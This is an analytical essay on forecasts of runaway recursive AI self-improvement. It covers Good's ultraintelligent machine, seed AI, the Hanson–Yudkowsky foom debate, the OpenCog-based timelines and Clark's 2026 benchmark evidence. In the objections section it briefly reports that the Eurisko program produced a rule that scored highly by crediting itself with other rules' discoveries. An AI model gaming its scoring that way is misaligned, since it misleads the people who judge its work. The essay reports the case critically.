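# Runaway self-improving AI within a decade or two: the case that all the required pieces already exist

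## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better. Researchers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, mostly as a distant prospect, but some forecasters think it is close. They say the development to watch for is a system that can learn and extend itself. They argue that every component of such a system already exists and only assembly and engineering remain, so self-improvement at an ever faster pace should begin within ten or twenty years. An early version of the argument, from the 2010s, relied on OpenCog, an open-source project to combine many AI techniques in one program. *Automating AI Research* (2026), by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes a related argument about language models.

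Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The threshold that matters is a system that can learn and extend itself. It need not match humans at everything, so long as it can acquire what it lacks.
2. The components of such a system exist.
3. What remains is integration, scale and engineering. No further insight stands in the way, where an insight is a new idea that changes what methods can do, as the Transformer (the network design underneath today's language models) did in 2017.
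4. That work takes ten to twenty years, or less.
5. Past the threshold, improvement feeds on itself and accelerates.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. Someone could reject only the claim about acceleration, agreeing that a self-extending system is the right thing to watch for and that engineers could put one together by the 2030s, but expecting it to improve itself about as fast as people improve AI now because each gain takes more work than the last. Someone else may agree about the threshold but think that no existing part can do what it requires, such as learning from experience in a way that lasts. The parts could also all exist and still be hard to join. Neuroscientists know a fair amount about what many regions of the brain do, but much less about how those regions together produce a mind.

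Steps 2 and 3 together make up the components claim, which is the first major point of disagreement. People who reject it think that a new insight is still needed. They may well expect an explosion once somebody has that insight, but they can't predict when, because nobody can schedule a discovery the way they can schedule engineering. A second group accepts the components claim and the timetable and rejects only the acceleration. They think AI will take over its own development but will not run away. The remaining group accepts all five steps and expects runaway self-improvement soon. This is the most demanding position because it requires every step to hold. A reader who gives each step a four in five chance, granted the steps before it, should give the whole argument about a one in three chance.

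### Models, agents and time horizons

A model is a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Developers set the weights by training the model rather than by hand. In training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of text or on practice problems, measures how far the output is from what the developers wanted, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so using a model does not improve it, and developers improve AI mainly by training again.

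LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a reference entry on the forum where much of the early debate took place, describes self-improvement as a program rewriting its own source code. A language model's code is short and its weights hold nearly everything, so the more plausible route is for the AI to do AI research and development, by writing the training code, running the experiments and choosing what to try next.

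A system can also improve through its own practice without doing so recursively. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, built in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing itself millions of times. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that within days it could defeat earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the best human players. But it got better only at Go, and the learning procedure its designers had written did not change during training.

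An agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a loop in which it acts, receives the result and acts again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The time horizon, a measure used by the independent evaluation group METR and cited constantly in this debate, is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes. Scientific American describes the horizon as how long a model can sustain a complex task before it fails, a common but slightly misleading reading. METR put OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about two hours and 42 minutes in November 2025, against a few minutes for the older GPT-4. A summary of Clark's essay, *Import AI 455* (2026), gives twelve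 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.

### Faster research, unaided successors and runaway improvement

The phrase "self-improving AI" covers several different events, and people often offer evidence for one of them as evidence for another.

The mildest form of self-improvement is AI speeding up the researchers who build it. People still set the goals and judge the results, while the AI does a growing share of the work in between. In October 2025 Clark, quoted in Scientific American, called this the stage of "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", and said that self-improving AI had not arrived. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Anthropic saw "early signs" of AI contributing to faster AI research and development.

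An AI building its successor with no human help would be a larger event. Clark puts the chance of that at 60% or more by the end of 2028, and The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives his figure for 2027 as 30%. He means a system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", which is a little weaker than the prediction Axios reports, that a model will fully train its successor. A company could own the system Clark describes and never let it work unsupervised.

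Neither event implies that improvement accelerates with no limit in sight. Suppose that an AI, working alone, needs twelve months to produce a successor that is one fixed step better. If each successor needs half as long as its predecessor to produce the next step, the rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the total never reaches 24 months however many generations follow. If every round takes twelve months, progress continues at one step a year indefinitely. If each step is so much harder than the last that it takes 50% longer, the rounds take 12, 18, 27 and about 40 months, so four generations take about eight years. All three cases are recursive self-improvement, but only the first is runaway self-improvement, in which each round is faster than the last.

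No real process would pass through endless generations in two years, because chips, electricity or physics would stop it at some point. How far it gets before then depends on whether each gain in ability outpaces the growing difficulty of the next gain. A demonstration that an AI can train its successor would not settle this, since it measures only the length of one round. Axios nonetheless used the headline "Intelligence explosion", another name for the runaway case, for its report on Clark's forecast and Anthropic's early signs.

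### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, though the idea is slightly older. Alan Turing said in 1951 that a thinking machine, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins the idea's modern history with this remark and a 1959 paper by Good. The classic statement is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people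 need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good also thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. This was his answer to people who saw no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person when it costs less to have a child.

It follows from the definition that a machine better than every human designer could improve on human designs, probably on its own, but not that the improvements would come quickly or stay large. The slowing sequence of 12, 18, 27 and 40 months fits Good's premises as well as the explosive one does. Good assumed the acceleration without arguing for it.

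Good also did not claim that all the required pieces already existed. He offered no blueprint for an ultraintelligent machine, called his paper speculative, and wrote that the field was still in the early stages of designing one. Some of his guesses about its form look right today. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would handle ordinary language easily and learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement. He also thought that somebody would more likely than not build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

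### Seed AI

In Good's account, a machine has to surpass every human at everything before the explosion can start. The argument's first step derives from the idea of a seed AI, which can start with less ability than that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, coined the term. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". At first it can improve only small parts of itself, and only where its programmers supply a clear measure of success. As its understanding grows, it takes on larger parts.

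Yudkowsky gives several reasons why a weak mind could be useful for self-improvement. Programs do not get bored with fiddly work. A machine might have something like a sense for code, as people have sight and hearing, and so program well with modest general intelligence. A project with an impressive early result could also attract the money to buy hundreds of times more computing power for its AI to use. By comparison, the human line took five million years to increase its prefrontal cortex about sixfold.

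In the same paper, Yudkowsky warns that a seed AI does not avoid the problem of general intelligence, because self-improvement helps only when there is already some intelligence to apply to it. Later users of the term have tended to leave this warning out. Most of the paper is about how to build the starting intelligence, which he thought would need many interdependent subsystems working as a whole, however crude each of them was. LessWrong's entry makes this first step sound easier, describing a program that begins with "a minimal intelligence" and improves over many iterations. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, surveys the wider literature on self-improving programs, including the limits that the theory of computation may place on them.

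### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Late in 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a shared blog about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, and whether a single system could get far ahead of the rest of the world by doing so. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and a later live debate. "Foom" imitates the sound of something going up all at once.

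Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to have a set of tools rapidly improve one another until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team astonished an audience in 1968 by showing the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. It then lost most of its funding and dispersed, without having become radically productive even at making tools. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If he is right, all the big ideas needed for self-improving AI could already exist and the remaining engineering could still be far more than one project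 can do.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was never closed, because inventions such as writing, science and computers each help people make the next one but leave the human brain unchanged. An AI that understood its own design could rework the intelligence that does the inventing. As support, he cited evolution, which produced humans from earlier apes under roughly constant selection pressure, apparently without needing exponentially more time for each increment of intelligence.

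Hanson found the growth story unconvincing because anyone can pick two things that speed each other up, ignore everything else, and get a curve that goes to infinity. He argued that dozens of factors interact in real economies, and that together they nearly always produce steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. For foom to happen, the feedback loop would have to be much stronger than the "muting effects" that work against it. Yudkowsky also took the many visible flaws in human thinking as a sign that it would be easy to improve on the human level. Hanson answered that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy does not tell you how to make a car.

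Hanson makes the stronger case in that exchange. The evolutionary argument gives some reason to think that minds well above the human level are possible, but very little reason to think that an AI would quickly find a way to reach that level. Hanson's own evidence also has a gap, because no past economy contained a machine that could do the research.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about speed more than they needed to. Hanson thought the claim was that an AI would improve by some twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky said that he expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before the AI had advanced nanotechnology. He also said that a foom lasting two years would serve his argument just as well. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* would class a two-year foom as soft, because it defines a hard takeoff as lasting minutes,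 days or months and a soft one as lasting years or decades. The five-step argument requires only that progress accelerates, which could happen without a lone winner if the whole industry sped up, with many firms copying one another and none far in front.

In a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011, Hanson allowed that a sudden local explosion had a small chance of happening, enough to justify some people working on it. Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team acquires some new deep insights, adds them to what others have published, and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. So Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the intelligence explosion, accepted the threshold and the acceleration but assumed that important ideas were still missing. The forecasters who relied on OpenCog thought the necessary ideas were already in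 print.

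## The early case: a self-extending system assembled from existing parts

Mark Friedenbach, a bitcoin developer who had studied AI privately for years, argued on LessWrong in 2013 and 2014 that a seed AI needed no further discoveries. He first did so in a discussion of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The workshop was in progress on 11 July 2013, according to MIRI's *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013). The second discussion was under a 2014 post, *Will AGI surprise the world?*. The post predicted that governments would respond to the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the whole range of intellectual problems, once leading scientists said it might be only two to six decades away. Friedenbach replied that AGI was already one to two decades away, or two to five years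 with a properly funded project.

His reason was that "all the pieces for a seed AGI exist" and had been shown to work, so only integration remained. The pieces included machine learning, planning and goal formation. Companies were improving each piece because each made money on its own, so he thought nobody could stop the work. In his view, a collection of narrow programs becomes a general one when it gains connections that let the programs use one another's results and a layer that lets the whole system examine and change itself when it meets a problem its designers did not plan for. He thought published designs already supplied both.

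### Becoming good at X

One critic objected that an AGI, by definition, performs at human level across a broad variety of tasks. In the best part of his case, Friedenbach replied that an AGI must be able to become good at any interesting task if doing so serves its goals and it has suitable inputs and enough processing power to learn, but it need not be good at any such task already.

This makes the builder's job look much smaller. Instead of supplying a working solution for every task on a long list, as the critic's definition requires, the builder only has to supply a learner good enough to work out the solutions itself. The builder no longer has to solve the understanding of ordinary language, which was among the hardest open problems of the time. Friedenbach's own design had no language component. Its programmers would give it goals in an artificial notation, a cross between a strict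 programming language and Lojban, an invented human language with a grammar based on logic.

Friedenbach's condition depends heavily on what counts as "enough processing power", though. In *CogPrime Overview*, Ben Goertzel (2012) points out that a very simple program could reach any level of general intelligence if efficiency did not matter, a result he credits to the theorist Marcus Hutter. So almost any learner meets the condition on an unlimited computer. The condition becomes demanding only because a seed AI has to become good at X within a few years, on hardware that somebody can afford.

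### OpenCog and CogPrime

Friedenbach based his estimates largely on the plans and code of OpenCog, a software project led by Goertzel, a mathematician by training. The software implemented only part of CogPrime, Goertzel's design for a complete mind. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014) describes the design at book length, and Friedenbach had read a draft of about a thousand pages.

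The design starts from a shared store of knowledge called the AtomSpace, which is a generalised hypergraph. In this kind of network, a link can join any number of nodes instead of just two, links can point to other links, and a node can contain a whole network. To record that cats eat mice, the system links a node for "eat" to an ordered list of "cat" and "mouse". Each node or link has four values: a probability, a measure of how much evidence supports it, and ratings of its current and long-term importance.

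Narrow techniques then plug into the store and work on its contents. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, a page from the project's wiki, describes a program that holds these plug-ins and schedules when each one runs. One of them, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), draws uncertain conclusions from uncertain premises. Another, MOSES, evolves small programs and keeps the ones that do best at a task. A third spreads attention through the store the way money moves through an economy.

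Goertzel expected general intelligence to come from these techniques helping one another when one gets stuck, which he called cognitive synergy. In his example, a robot in a preschool has to predict whether Bob, a new playmate, will become a regular visitor. PLN cannot infer the answer because the robot has too little information about Bob. The problem then goes to MOSES, along with lists of past visitors who did and did not keep coming. MOSES finds that older men in ties tend not to return. Bob is an older man in a tuxedo, so this rule does not quite apply, but PLN can infer that a tuxedo is also formal dress and extend the rule to him.

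The system stores procedures in the same place as facts, so in principle a technique for reasoning about cats can also be used to reason about the system's own methods and replace them. Friedenbach compared this to Lisp, a programming language in which programs have the same form as the data they work on. He wrote that OpenCog had access to its own source code.

That was only partly true of the system as Goertzel described it. Some procedures in the store were labels for functions written in the programming language C++. PLN could call these functions but could not reason about the code inside them. Goertzel also expected self-improvement to come late. He wrote that a sufficiently advanced AGI of this type should be able to "radically self-improve" by proving theorems about its code and converting its programs into faster equivalents. Friedenbach wanted a much weaker system to start doing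 this.

OpenCog's working demonstrations were modest. In 2007 and 2008, an early version controlled virtual dogs that learned tricks by imitation and reward and obeyed simple commands. Goertzel conceded they were not close to real dogs in intelligence. His team then worked with a small humanoid robot, and later with characters in a game resembling Minecraft that were supposed to watch somebody build steps to a high object and later apply the idea themselves. His goal was a robot that could respond well when a teacher asked it to use blocks to build something the teacher had never seen. He thought a system able to do this properly would not be far from adult human intelligence.

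### The pruning experiment

A complete design of this kind has many parts, but Friedenbach thought most of them were unnecessary at the start. He proposed an experiment that anyone could try on paper.

1. Draw a diagram of a full human-level AGI, with all its specialised programs and the connections between them. He doubted that it would fit on ten sheets.
2. Remove one component, rearranging the connections if that helps.
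3. Ask whether the remaining parts could reliably recreate it, given the necessary inputs and processing power. If they could, leave it out.
4. If they could not, work out the least capable substitute that would let the rest recreate it, and put that in.
5. Repeat until nothing more can go. Then start again from a different diagram, because removing one part at a time can end at a design that is smaller than its neighbours but not the smallest possible.

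Friedenbach's own attempt left him with about a dozen general-purpose learning methods, an architecture to link them, an internal language that could represent anything, and some basic scaffolding. He expected the system to be very slow at first and to spend much of its time "dreaming", or reviewing its memories for ways to improve its own processes. Each improvement, he thought, would make later ones easier.

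The experiment is a good way to find out what somebody believes about learning, but a poor test of whether the belief is true, because step 3 requires a prediction about a system that nobody has built. If the answer is a mistaken yes, the design loses something that it needs and cannot rebuild, and nothing on paper reveals the error. Each deletion also makes the design depend more on the remaining learning methods. Another participant in the discussion doubted that general intelligence could be reached except by combining many specialised modules, since nobody knew how far "universal" learning methods could handle real problems. Goertzel had a similar worry, and gave CogPrime separate mechanisms for facts, skills, experiences and sensations because he thought one mechanism for everything would be too inefficient on the available computers. Pruning removes this specialisation.

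Friedenbach was largely right about language. Language models learned it through general training on text, with no hand-built grammar. But their developers used a network design that did not exist in 2014 and far more computing power than any small project had, so the example supports his idea of pruning more than his claim that the parts were already available.

### The schedule

Friedenbach had little respect for surveys that ask AI researchers when AGI will arrive, and he told people to disregard his own opinion too. He wanted them to approach the question as an engineer would approach any large project, by choosing a design, listing the tasks, working out which depend on others, and removing as much uncertainty as possible. The longest chain of dependent tasks, the critical path, then gives the shortest possible schedule.

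He estimated that a published design such as CogPrime would take ten to twenty years with the money and people then available. With full funding, he estimated about five years, and he said the leaders of the project he had in mind agreed. He thought his own pruned design would take two years with unlimited resources, or three to four years if the right people built it in a basement.

The figures are reasonably consistent. Goertzel wrote that a design like CogPrime would need "at least dozens" of expert-years to refine, implement and test. If it took sixty, twelve experts would need five years and four would need fifteen. An OpenCog roadmap from about the same time was more optimistic than Friedenbach's basic estimate, scheduling an artificial scientist running a small biology laboratory for 2017 or 2018 and full human-level AGI for 2019 to 2021.

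However, a critical path is only as reliable as its list of tasks. Builders can list the tasks for a bridge because they have built other bridges. Friedenbach admitted that there would be "unknown unknowns" and expected practical work to uncover them. Goertzel's design makes them unusually hard to uncover early, because he thought almost no meaningful test was possible until nearly all of the system was running together. PLN or MOSES might work well alone without giving much evidence about whether the whole system would think. The largest uncertainty would therefore remain until the end of the schedule, when most of the money had been spent.

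Friedenbach also allowed little time for delay. In 2013 he estimated ten years at existing effort, then raised this to fifteen using a common rule of thumb for software projects. He went back to roughly ten because he thought funding was likely to grow, and concluded that a hard takeoff in the 2020s was more likely than not. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, had a median date of about 2065 for AGI and found OpenCog "pretty unpromising". He said, though, that if MIRI had believed in a date around 2025, it would have abandoned its longer-term projects, tried to persuade every wealthy person it knew, and spent the money on mathematicians to work on safety.

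### Objections at the time

Several people thought Friedenbach was confusing access to code with the ability to improve it. One wrote that representing code as data is trivial, and that "the hard problem is making a machine reason about code". Decades of self-modifying programs in Lisp had not led to AGI. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could rewrite the rules of thumb guiding its own search, had not led to AGI either. Its successes included fleet designs that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982, but it also produced a rule that earned a high rating merely by adding its own name to the record of other rules' discoveries. Another commenter made the general point that reflection without strong methods for self-modification lets a program "mess itself up".

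Friedenbach replied that machine learning already involved programs writing programs. He argued that a trained classifier is a program, and that no human could write a better one by hand under the same conditions. His design went further by having some components reason about the classifiers that other components had produced. The critic objected that a pocket calculator computes cosines faster than Newton could, but is not better than him at mathematics. He asked whether Friedenbach's system could write a simple program from a description in English, or compete in a programming contest, and said that a machine that could program like a person looked at least twenty years away.

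The critic had the stronger argument but the less accurate forecast. A program that builds classifiers searches within a space its designers defined, and improving the program itself is a different task. Language models can now do both things the critic asked for, well within twenty years, but they were not developed from OpenCog's components.

A more technical objection appealed to Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s. It implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, if a checker could always tell whether a program returns zero on every input, it could be used to determine whether any program P finishes. We could build a new program that ignores its own input, runs P, and returns zero if P finishes. The new program returns zero on every input exactly when P finishes,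 so checking the new program would settle whether P does. Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can decide that for every program.

The objector concluded that a self-improving AI could make only small changes. It might specify a few of its parts exactly and speed them up in ways it could prove safe. But it could not prove that a change to its core logic was an improvement, or even that the new version did the same job as the old one.

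Another participant gave what seems the right answer. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but a self-improving system does not need one, because it can skip the programs it cannot judge. Human programmers have never had a general method for proving their changes correct either. The system can look for a promising change, try to prove that it is safe, and move on to another if it finds no proof within a fixed time. It will miss some good changes because it cannot prove them, but the theorem does not imply that provable ones are rare. It could also skip the proof, test whether the new version performs better, as modern self-modifying programs generally do, and accept some risk of error.

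The same objector had said that OpenCog reasoned in certainties and so could not weigh risks of this kind. Friedenbach pointed out that PLN, its central reasoning system, works with probabilities throughout, and the objector agreed to look at it again. But in the same reply, Friedenbach said he thought PLN was the wrong probabilistic logic to use, which weakens the claim that all the pieces of the design already work.

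The most serious difficulty was integration, and some of the people who raised it were sympathetic. One shared Friedenbach's timeline but did not endorse OpenCog's algorithms, and expected the field to soon have all the pieces and face the question of how to combine them into an agent. Another agreed that most or all of the pieces existed but thought combining them was the hard part. A third, a self-described layman, had the impression that OpenCog was a heap of code left by contributors with different aims. He asked how the system could ever understand itself if it was too complicated for anyone to follow.

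Goertzel's account supports these doubts more than it supports Friedenbach. He agreed that people could build human-level AGI from existing technologies. But he also wrote that "the main missing ingredient in AI so far" was close cooperation between components, and that nobody had yet integrated them correctly. He expected the right integration, which he called the "secret sauce", to produce certain large-scale structures across the system's whole store of knowledge, including a model of itself, that no single algorithm was known to produce. Friedenbach had counted it as progress that AGI designs no longer relied on intelligence somehow emerging, yet his leading example did rely on emergence. If no one knows how to combine the parts so that these structures emerge, then integration is a research problem and may need an insight of its own.

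Nobody could check Friedenbach's two-year estimate, because he refused to publish the pruned design. If he was right, he would be posting instructions for a catastrophe. Critics answered that keeping research private also hides its mistakes, and that he had no published work in the field to make up for this. One sensibly suggested that he send the plan in confidence to a few long-standing members of the forum. If even one of them was convinced, the rest would have some reason to listen. His secrecy may have been sincere and even correct, but it left readers with only his confidence as evidence. The public case therefore has to rest on the slower estimates, which concern designs that other people could read.

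### What became of OpenCog

Nobody finished CogPrime on OpenCog. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces OpenCog back through two earlier systems to the late 1990s. In 2008 the team released much of the second system, Novamente, as open-source code, and this became OpenCog. As it grew, the developers found it hard to scale and use. When two of them connected it to a library for training neural networks, OpenCog ran much slower than the networks, especially on graphics chips. Around 2020 some developers began to consider rebuilding the system almost from scratch, and the result was Hyperon.

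These engineering problems count against the schedule, which depended on building on the existing code, but they don't prove the design wrong, since nobody ever ran the full version. The rewrite also bears on Friedenbach's 2014 claim that OpenCog already had something close to a store that can transform itself in useful ways. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) presents such a store as a goal still to be reached. Hyperon has a new programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are part of the shared store and can rewrite other parts of it. Alexey Potapov, one of its main developers, explains that the team wanted to write as little as possible in an ordinary language such as Python because the system cannot inspect or reason about code written there.

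In October 2023, ten years after Friedenbach's first forecast, Goertzel and colleagues still described Hyperon as software in progress. They remained optimistic about it, and they did not think that large language models, or any system centred on them, would reach human-level AGI.

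## The 2026 case: AI development is mostly engineering that machines can do

Unlike Goertzel, people who claim today that all the components exist usually have language models in mind. In May 2026 Clark wrote that "all the pieces are in place" for automating the engineering side of AI development. Friedenbach had used nearly the same words about techniques that somebody would have to join into one program. Clark was referring to the skills an AI developer uses at work, such as writing code, rerunning published experiments, tuning a model and speeding up training. A single language-model agent can already attempt all of these, and it can hand parts of a job to other agents and check what they return. The model therefore provides much of the integration that OpenCog's developers never finished. Researchers can also test each skill separately, so Clark's version of the claim is far easier to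 check.

Clark does not think AI can yet do all of the research side, meaning choosing what to try and coming up with the ideas behind it. He expects that models will either become creative enough as developers scale them up or manage without much creativity, so he puts the chance that AI will build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at 60%. His estimate for 2027 is 30% because he thinks AI research needs some creativity and unorthodox insight, and in May 2026 he saw only early signs of either. He expects a proof of concept sooner, in which a small model trains its successor from start to finish, because frontier models cost much more and many skilled people work on them.

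In June, the company's Anthropic Institute published a second statement of the case. *When AI builds itself* argues that AI "is rarely advanced by 'eureka!' moments" and that most of the work between them is now within reach of Anthropic's models. Clark wrote it with Marina Favaro, so it adds little independent support for his own essay. Anthropic also sells these models and gains if customers and investors believe they are powerful. But much of the evidence comes from outside the company, and both pieces concede a good deal.

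Clark accepts that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the overall trend. He writes that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, and that it is unclear how much of AI research, as opposed to engineering, it can automate. If nobody has automated AI development by the end of 2028, he will take that as a sign of "some fundamental deficiency" in current methods that people will have to invent a way around. Anthropic reports that Claude still has large gaps in judgement in choosing goals, and that nobody knows whether today's training methods can close them. It also describes a future in which progress stalls until somebody replaces the Transformer. Anthropic considers this unlikely, while people who reject the components claim expect it, so the two camps disagree here more about how likely it is than about whether it is possible.

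### Scaling up and fixing what breaks

The argument depends on a description of how AI progress normally happens. Developers take a working system and scale it up, usually by increasing the data or computing power. Something then goes wrong at the larger scale. For example, training may become unstable, or expensive chips may sit idle because data reaches them too slowly. Engineers find and fix the cause, and the developers scale up again. Clark calls most of this "meat and potatoes" engineering.

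He says much the same about research. Many experiments repeat an earlier one with different settings. Intuition helps in choosing which settings to vary, but a program can search through them too. He mentions neural architecture search, an older technique in which software automatically tests many network designs. The exceptions are ideas like mixture-of-experts models, which save computation by using only some of their parts on each input, and the Transformer. According to Anthropic, such ideas arrive years apart.

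The argument is that most progress comes from the loop of scaling and fixing, and that machines can now do the steps of that loop. AI could therefore keep improving itself even if no machine ever has a radical idea. Clark allows that it would improve more slowly than a system that could also produce new insights.

In one incident at Anthropic, a machine did one of these steps. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found an obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two or three days. The company chose the example, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude succeeds at such work, and we need tests to measure that.

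### The engineering tests

Clark relies mainly on five tests. Their scores rose as follows.

| Test | What the AI has to do | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fix a real reported bug in an open-source program so that the project's own tests pass | About 2% (Claude 2, late 2023) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) |
| CORE-Bench, hardest tasks | Rerun the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results | About 21.5% (GPT-4o, September 2024) | 95.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025) |
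| MLE-bench | Build machine-learning systems for 75 past contests from the data-science site Kaggle | 16.9% (o1, October 2024) | 64.4% (Gemini 3, February 2026) |
| PostTrainBench | Train a small existing model further so that it does better on a chosen benchmark | None given | 25–28% (Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, April 2026), against 51% for models tuned by people |
| Anthropic's training-speed task | Make the code that trains a small language model run faster | 2.9 times faster (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | 52 times faster (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) |

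SWE-bench comes closest to ordinary programming work. A score of 94% is probably near the highest possible, because large test sets usually contain some faulty questions. CORE-Bench gives the AI a paper's code and requires it to get the code running, which means installing the right software and searching the output for the answers. That is a real and tedious part of research, though a little narrower than Clark makes it sound when he discusses the benchmark under the heading of implementing entire scientific papers. One of CORE-Bench's creators has declared the benchmark solved.

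No later model could improve much on either of those scores, but MLE-bench and PostTrainBench still left plenty of room for improvement in the spring of 2026. Developers have released stronger models since then, so the spring scores probably understate what AI can do at the end of the year. Evaluators have also moved to harder tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

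PostTrainBench deserves more attention than the rest because its task is itself a piece of AI development. An agent gets one of four small models and one of seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, programming, health and other subjects, and must raise the model's score on that benchmark. The human figure comes from the versions of the same models that their developers tuned for release. The comparison is unfair in both directions. The developers were professional teams, probably with far more time and computing power, but they were making models for general use, while the agent had to improve only one score at a time. Even with that advantage, the agent got only about half as far. In April 2026, then, AI was less able to do this part of the job than Clark's summary suggests.

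In one test, Claude gets working code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor and must make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Its average speed-up was 2.9 times in May 2025, 16.5 times that November, 30 times in February 2026 and 52 times in April. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training. Engineers have already spent years on the code that trains frontier models, so a 52-fold gain there is very unlikely. The models can still be compared with each other because they all started from the same code. The comparison with people is weaker because it is based on one person's working day, not on what a good team would achieve in a month.

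Clark also points to a growing body of work on kernels, the low-level code that runs operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip. Faster kernels make models cheaper to train and use. He notes that this work suits AI unusually well because a computer can check whether a new kernel gives the right answer and runs faster than the old one.

In all five tests, somebody other than the machine chose the goal and wrote the scoring rule. The tests are good evidence that machines can make a repair once somebody has said what counts as repaired. In a real training run, the engineers may not know that anything has broken. A model can come out slightly worse than it should have without any error message, and somebody has to suspect this before anyone can look for the cause.

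### How METR measures time horizons

A benchmark with a maximum score stops being useful once models get close to that score. METR intended its time horizon metric to stay useful for longer, because there is no limit on how long a task can take a human. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it.

1. METR assembles more than a hundred self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score.
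2. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate.
3. It gives a model tools and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers then check the runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50%.

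The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. Take a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1. Its chance is about 73% on a one-hour task and 27% on a four-hour task. To find the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, we solve for t and get about 46 minutes. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, and for work that has to be reliable it is the more relevant of the two.

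A two-hour horizon means a model succeeds about 50% of the time across two-hour tasks as a group, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In Clark's figures, the horizon rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and about six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025. It doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recently about every four. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be around 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, after Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, she withdrew that forecast as too conservative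 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks for a more precise estimate, and by May it was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

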